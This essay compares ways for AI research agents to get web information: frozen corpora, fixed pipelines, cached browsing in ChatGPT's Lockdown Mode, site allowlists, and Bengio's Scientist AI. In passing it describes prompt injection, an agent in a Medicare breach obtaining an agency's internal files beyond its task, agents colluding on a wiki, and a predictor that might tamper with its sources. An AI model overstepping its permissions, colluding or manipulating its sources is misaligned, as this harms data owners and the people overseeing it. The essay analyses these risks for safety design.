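|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 19.5% | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.4% | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 14.6% | 35.4% |

The first column shows how much worse the models do without web access. The real difference may be larger, because Chen and colleagues suspect that GPT-5 and o3 saw BrowseComp questions in training.

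GPT-5 scored 59.9% with live Google search. On the frozen collection, it scored four points lower with the weaker retriever and ten points higher with the stronger one. Freezing the documents therefore lowered GPT-5's score less than using a poor retriever did. The models are all from 2025, and only GPT-5 was also tested with live search. When the researchers gave GPT-4.1 all the evidence documents for each question, it answered 93.5% correctly, so most of its errors when searching came from not finding the right documents.

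### What this says about live browsing

The comparison flatters the frozen collection, because the researchers made sure it contained the evidence for every question. An ordinary collection would contain it for only some share $\kappa$ of the questions. If the model's accuracy is $a_1$ when the evidence is there and $a_0$ when it isn't, its overall accuracy is

$$A = \kappa a_1 + (1-\kappa)a_0$$

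For GPT-5 with the better retriever, $a_1$ is about 0.70. If it answered the questions the collection doesn't cover from memory, $a_0$ would be about 0.26, and the collection would have to cover 77% of the questions to match live search. But the models in *LiveBrowseComp* averaged about 6% when they searched a collection without the evidence, and with that figure for $a_0$, the collection would have to cover 84%. A collection might cover that many questions about well-known companies, but probably not about county ferries.

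A larger collection improves coverage but makes each document harder to find. When Chen and colleagues added more than nine million web pages, the accuracy of the open model Qwen3-32B fell from 10.4% to 7.1%.

BrowseComp-Plus removed 42 questions that depended on distances from Google Maps, since stored pages can't replace a service that calculates a new answer for each request. The researchers also acknowledge that their collection doesn't fully capture interactive pages and multimedia. The benchmark is good evidence that models can do research in a frozen corpus when it contains the right documents, but it can't show how often a frozen corpus would contain them.

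### Fixed pipelines and self-directed search

The same experiment allows a rough comparison between a fixed search and searches that the model chooses. With the whole question as a single query, the top 100 documents from Qwen3-Embedding-8B included 47.7% of the evidence documents. GPT-5 wrote its own queries for the same retriever and retrieved 79.0% of the evidence documents. It made about 22 searches with five results each, for a total of at most about 109 documents. With BM25, the single query retrieved 4.7% of the evidence documents and GPT-5's searches retrieved 61.7%.

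The two methods retrieved about the same number of documents, so the gain came mostly from better queries. This is only indirect evidence about fixed pipelines, because a pipeline could also split the question into parts before searching.

*A Hierarchical Tree-based approach for creating Configurable and Static Deep Research Agent* (Prateek, 2025) describes a pipeline in which the user sets a depth and a breadth. A language model divides the topic into subtopics, up to the number set by the breadth, then divides each of those again with the breadth reduced by two, until it reaches the set depth. At a depth of 2 and a breadth of 5, the system can reach at most $5 \times 3 = 15$ narrow topics. For a question about the investment philosophies of Warren Buffett, Charlie Munger and Duan Yongping, it researched nine narrow topics.

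The system scored 34.72 on DeepResearch Bench, a test of research reports, when running on Gemini 2.5 Pro with those settings, and lower settings gave lower scores. Measuring how much the fixed structure lowers the score would require comparing the system with one that has the same model and budget but can change its plan.

Before a run starts, the user of such a pipeline knows roughly how large it can get. But unlike the model in the ferry example, the system can't change its plan partway through.

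### Cached browsing in ChatGPT

Lockdown Mode, an optional security setting in OpenAI's ChatGPT, lets the model read only cached copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live request outside OpenAI's network. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) announced the setting for organizations in February, and personal accounts began to get it in June.

OpenAI designed Lockdown Mode to prevent leaks through prompt injection, not to make ChatGPT less of an agent. The help page *Lockdown Mode* warns that an instruction in a stored page could still make an answer wrong. But the model can't send private information to an attacker by opening a web address.

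Cached browsing also avoids most of the side effects of live reading. A crawler had to visit the page to copy it, but it did so before the official asked her question, and one copy can serve many users. The page owners see no sign of her question, though OpenAI still receives it.

Lockdown Mode turns off deep research and agent mode altogether, rather than restricting deep research to cached pages. OpenAI explains that it disables some features entirely when it can't provide "strong deterministic guarantees of data safety", but it doesn't say what the obstacle is for deep research. ChatGPT users can therefore have an ordinary chat with cached search or a research run on the live web, but not a long research run over cached pages. BrowseComp-Plus suggests that research over cached pages could answer many questions if the cache were large enough.

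The Next Web judged in *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* that the mode removes most of what makes ChatGPT's research and agent features useful. Users can switch it off for a single chat, and they will be most tempted to do so when the cached pages don't contain the answer. OpenAI says that data could still leak through connected apps, and that the setting doesn't affect network access in Codex, its coding agent.

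### Permitted sites and proposed searches

Codex lets developers list the domains it may contact and limit the kinds of request it may send. The request limit matters because a model could otherwise post on a permitted site. If the German wiki had been on the list, the list alone wouldn't have kept agents from filling it with messages.

A list works well when the user already knows where the answer is. The official would probably have listed the county's website and perhaps a statistics agency, but she would have had no reason to add the state auditor, whose review contained the 2014 figures.

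If the model only proposes searches, it can suggest the auditor, and the official can decide whether to look. She can also delete a patient's name from a query before anyone outside sees it. A simple program could approve proposals much faster, for example by rejecting any query that contains a name from her private files. But it would miss several harmless-looking searches that together reveal that the county may close the ferry. To catch that, the checker has to predict what a request would lead to, which is one of the jobs Yoshua Bengio, a leading machine-learning researcher, has in mind for a system he calls Scientist AI.

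### What Scientist AI would compute

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that estimates how likely an answer is to be true and has no goals in the world. The paper is probably the strongest current case for a question answerer that isn't an agent, because its approach is meant to keep goals from forming during training, as well as limit what the finished system can do. The proposal is still a research plan, and nobody has built the full system.

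The design has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data $D$, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions. Given a question $X$ and a possible answer $Y$, the ideal output is an average over all the theories $\theta$:

$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid D)\,P(Y \mid X, \theta)$$

A theory gets more weight if it fits the data well and less if it takes many words to state. Each extra bit of description halves the theory's prior probability, so ten extra bits reduce it by a factor of 1,024. No computer could go through every theory, so a neural network would learn to approximate the result.

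Suppose the ferry lost passengers in 2025, and the data support two explanations equally well, a fare increase and a new bridge. Lowering the fare would bring passengers back with a probability of 0.9 if the fare increase was the cause, and 0.2 if the bridge was. Scientist AI should answer 0.55, the average of the two, whereas a system that settled on one explanation would be overconfident whichever it chose.

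The system would also separate facts from claims. If a tourism site describes the ferry as cheap, the training data record only that the site made this claim, and the system would have to infer whether it is true. An ordinary language model learns to continue text as people would, including people who are mistaken or trying to sell something.

These systems differ from today's research models mainly in how they are trained. OpenAI trained its deep research model by letting it search and rewarding good results. By contrast, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) requires "consequence-invariant training", in which the system learns from a fixed dataset and nothing may favour one version of it over another because of what its answers would bring about. Any later observations of the results of its answers can enter only the dataset for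 a new training run. This is close to Karnofsky's original tool, which also worked from data it already had.

### How it would choose experiments

A scientist who never collects new data won't get far, and the 2025 plan includes a way to choose experiments. It scores each one by information gain, the amount by which the result should reduce uncertainty about which theory is right:

$$I(\theta; O \mid e) = H(\theta) - \mathbb{E}_{O}\big[H(\theta \mid O, e)\big]$$

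Here $e$ is the experiment, $O$ is its outcome, and $H$ measures uncertainty in bits. In the ferry example, two equally likely theories give one bit of uncertainty. Lowering the fare for a month would remove about 0.40 bits on average. Asking passengers whether they like the boat would remove none if both theories predict the same replies.

Trying every possible experiment isn't practical, so the system would learn from simulated ones. It picks a candidate experiment, draws a theory from the world model, and simulates the outcome as if that theory were true. From many of these simulations, one network learns to estimate information gain, and another learns to propose experiments, favouring those with high estimates. A second copy of Scientist AI screens out dangerous or unethical proposals. People then carry out the experiments and add the results to the data.

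Information gain is similar to the value of information, but it measures how much the system learns about the theories, whether or not this changes anyone's decision. A web search can be treated as a small experiment, so a system could use the same method to choose its searches.

This brings some agency back, because the system now selects actions for a purpose, even if only to reduce uncertainty. By itself, the score also has the same weakness as a reward for correct answers. The county's accounts behind the staff login would score very well because they would settle the cost question better than any newspaper. Bengio and colleagues recognize the related danger that the system might propose tampering with the sources of information, and they would exclude such "hacking" from the experiments it may consider.

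The design stays closer to a tool because people perform the experiments. If software ran each proposal immediately and fed the result into the next question, the system would be doing a research run. Bengio and colleagues write that one could turn Scientist AI into an agent by feeding its outputs and new observations back into its next query. Having people perform the experiments is therefore hard to combine with running eighty searches in twenty minutes.

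### Objections to Scientist AI

Contrary to one objection, a question answerer does not seem to become an agent just because people act on its answers. If the official always did the opposite of what a forecast suggested, a system with the goal of saving the ferry would change its forecasts once it learned this. Scientist AI, if it worked as designed, would still give 0.55 when she asked about the fare.

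Forecasts that make themselves true are a harder problem. If the system announces that the ferry will probably close, the crew may leave, causing it to close, whereas a forecast that it will probably survive may lead them to stay and keep it running. Either forecast could be accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one to give. Under the 2025 plan, the system would estimate the probability in an imagined world where nobody sees the forecast. In the 2026 version, separate software chooses between the forecasts using a written rule that people can inspect.

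Training could also produce a system with hidden goals by accident. Bengio and colleagues answer with a mathematical bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous system:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \cdot R_{\text{shell}}$$

If untrained systems are grouped by how well they fit the training target, $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous systems in any group. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. As an invented example, if $R_{\text{shell}}$ were one in a billion and $C_{\text{bad}}$ were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous system would be at most one in a million. The researchers expect both numbers to be small, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors and nothing in training rewards those errors. But the proof assumes that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is finite, and without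 measured values, the bound only states what someone would have to show to establish that the probability is low.

The argument also covers only the predictor, not prompt injection or the safety of any agent built around the predictor. This leaves out much of a research product, because the software that runs the searches would be part of that agent. *AI Safety*, a 2026 paper, therefore places Scientist AI within a larger set of partly independent checks.

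Gwern's economic argument applies here too, because the people who carry out the experiments would be the slowest part of the process. If companies replaced those people with agents, Scientist AI would no longer be an alternative to agents, but it could still make them safer by acting as a guardrail, estimating the risk of harm from each action an agent proposes and blocking those above a set limit.

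### Drexler's bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler argues that people can get the benefits of very capable AI from services that perform bounded tasks with limited time and resources. In his view, these services can have some agency, but none of the tasks requires a general agent with lasting goals.

Gwern expects competition to favour agents anyway. The nightly due diligence job shows how this could happen in small steps, because each report is a bounded task but nobody is present between reports.

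The Medicare breach points to another weakness in Drexler's view, which is that limiting a task doesn't limit the means an agent uses to complete it. Finding one spending figure is about as bounded as a task can be, yet the agent obtained a government agency's internal files. A defender of Drexler can fairly answer that permissions are resources too, and that a service for finding statistics should never have been able to create a file on somebody's server. With that addition, his view becomes an argument for the restrictions in the table above.

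Limits on each service may also fail when services work together. Bengio and colleagues think narrow agents with sufficiently limited abilities might be safe enough, but warn that the agents could collude. The agents on the German wiki each had their own research task but still passed one another answers.

### Which questions need the live web

With the web off, a model can explain how to adjust a subsidy for inflation, or do the calculation if the official pastes in the figures. One fixed search is enough to find the time of the last ferry if the timetable is on a single page. A frozen corpus can support the full comparison between 2014 and 2024 if it contains the audit and the accounts. Scientist AI would be most useful for questions that no page answers, such as whether a lower fare would bring passengers back, but someone would have to supply any facts newer than its data.

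How well cached pages work for current facts depends on how often the facts change. If a page changes at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ times a day and the developer copies it every $r$ days, the chance that the copy is out of date at a random moment is

$$1 - \frac{1 - e^{-\lambda r}}{\lambda r}$$

If changes come at random times, the cached copy of a timetable that changes twice a year is out of date about 8% of the time when the cache refreshes monthly. A notice of delays that changes about once an hour is out of date about 96% of the time in a cache that refreshes daily.

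Live access is therefore necessary for facts that change faster than the cache is updated, for services that calculate an answer on request, and for pages too obscure for anyone to have stored. A list of permitted sites is enough for many of these questions, because the official usually knows which site reports delays. If she doesn't know where the answer might be, a model that proposes searches can still find it on the live web, but only as quickly as someone approves each search.
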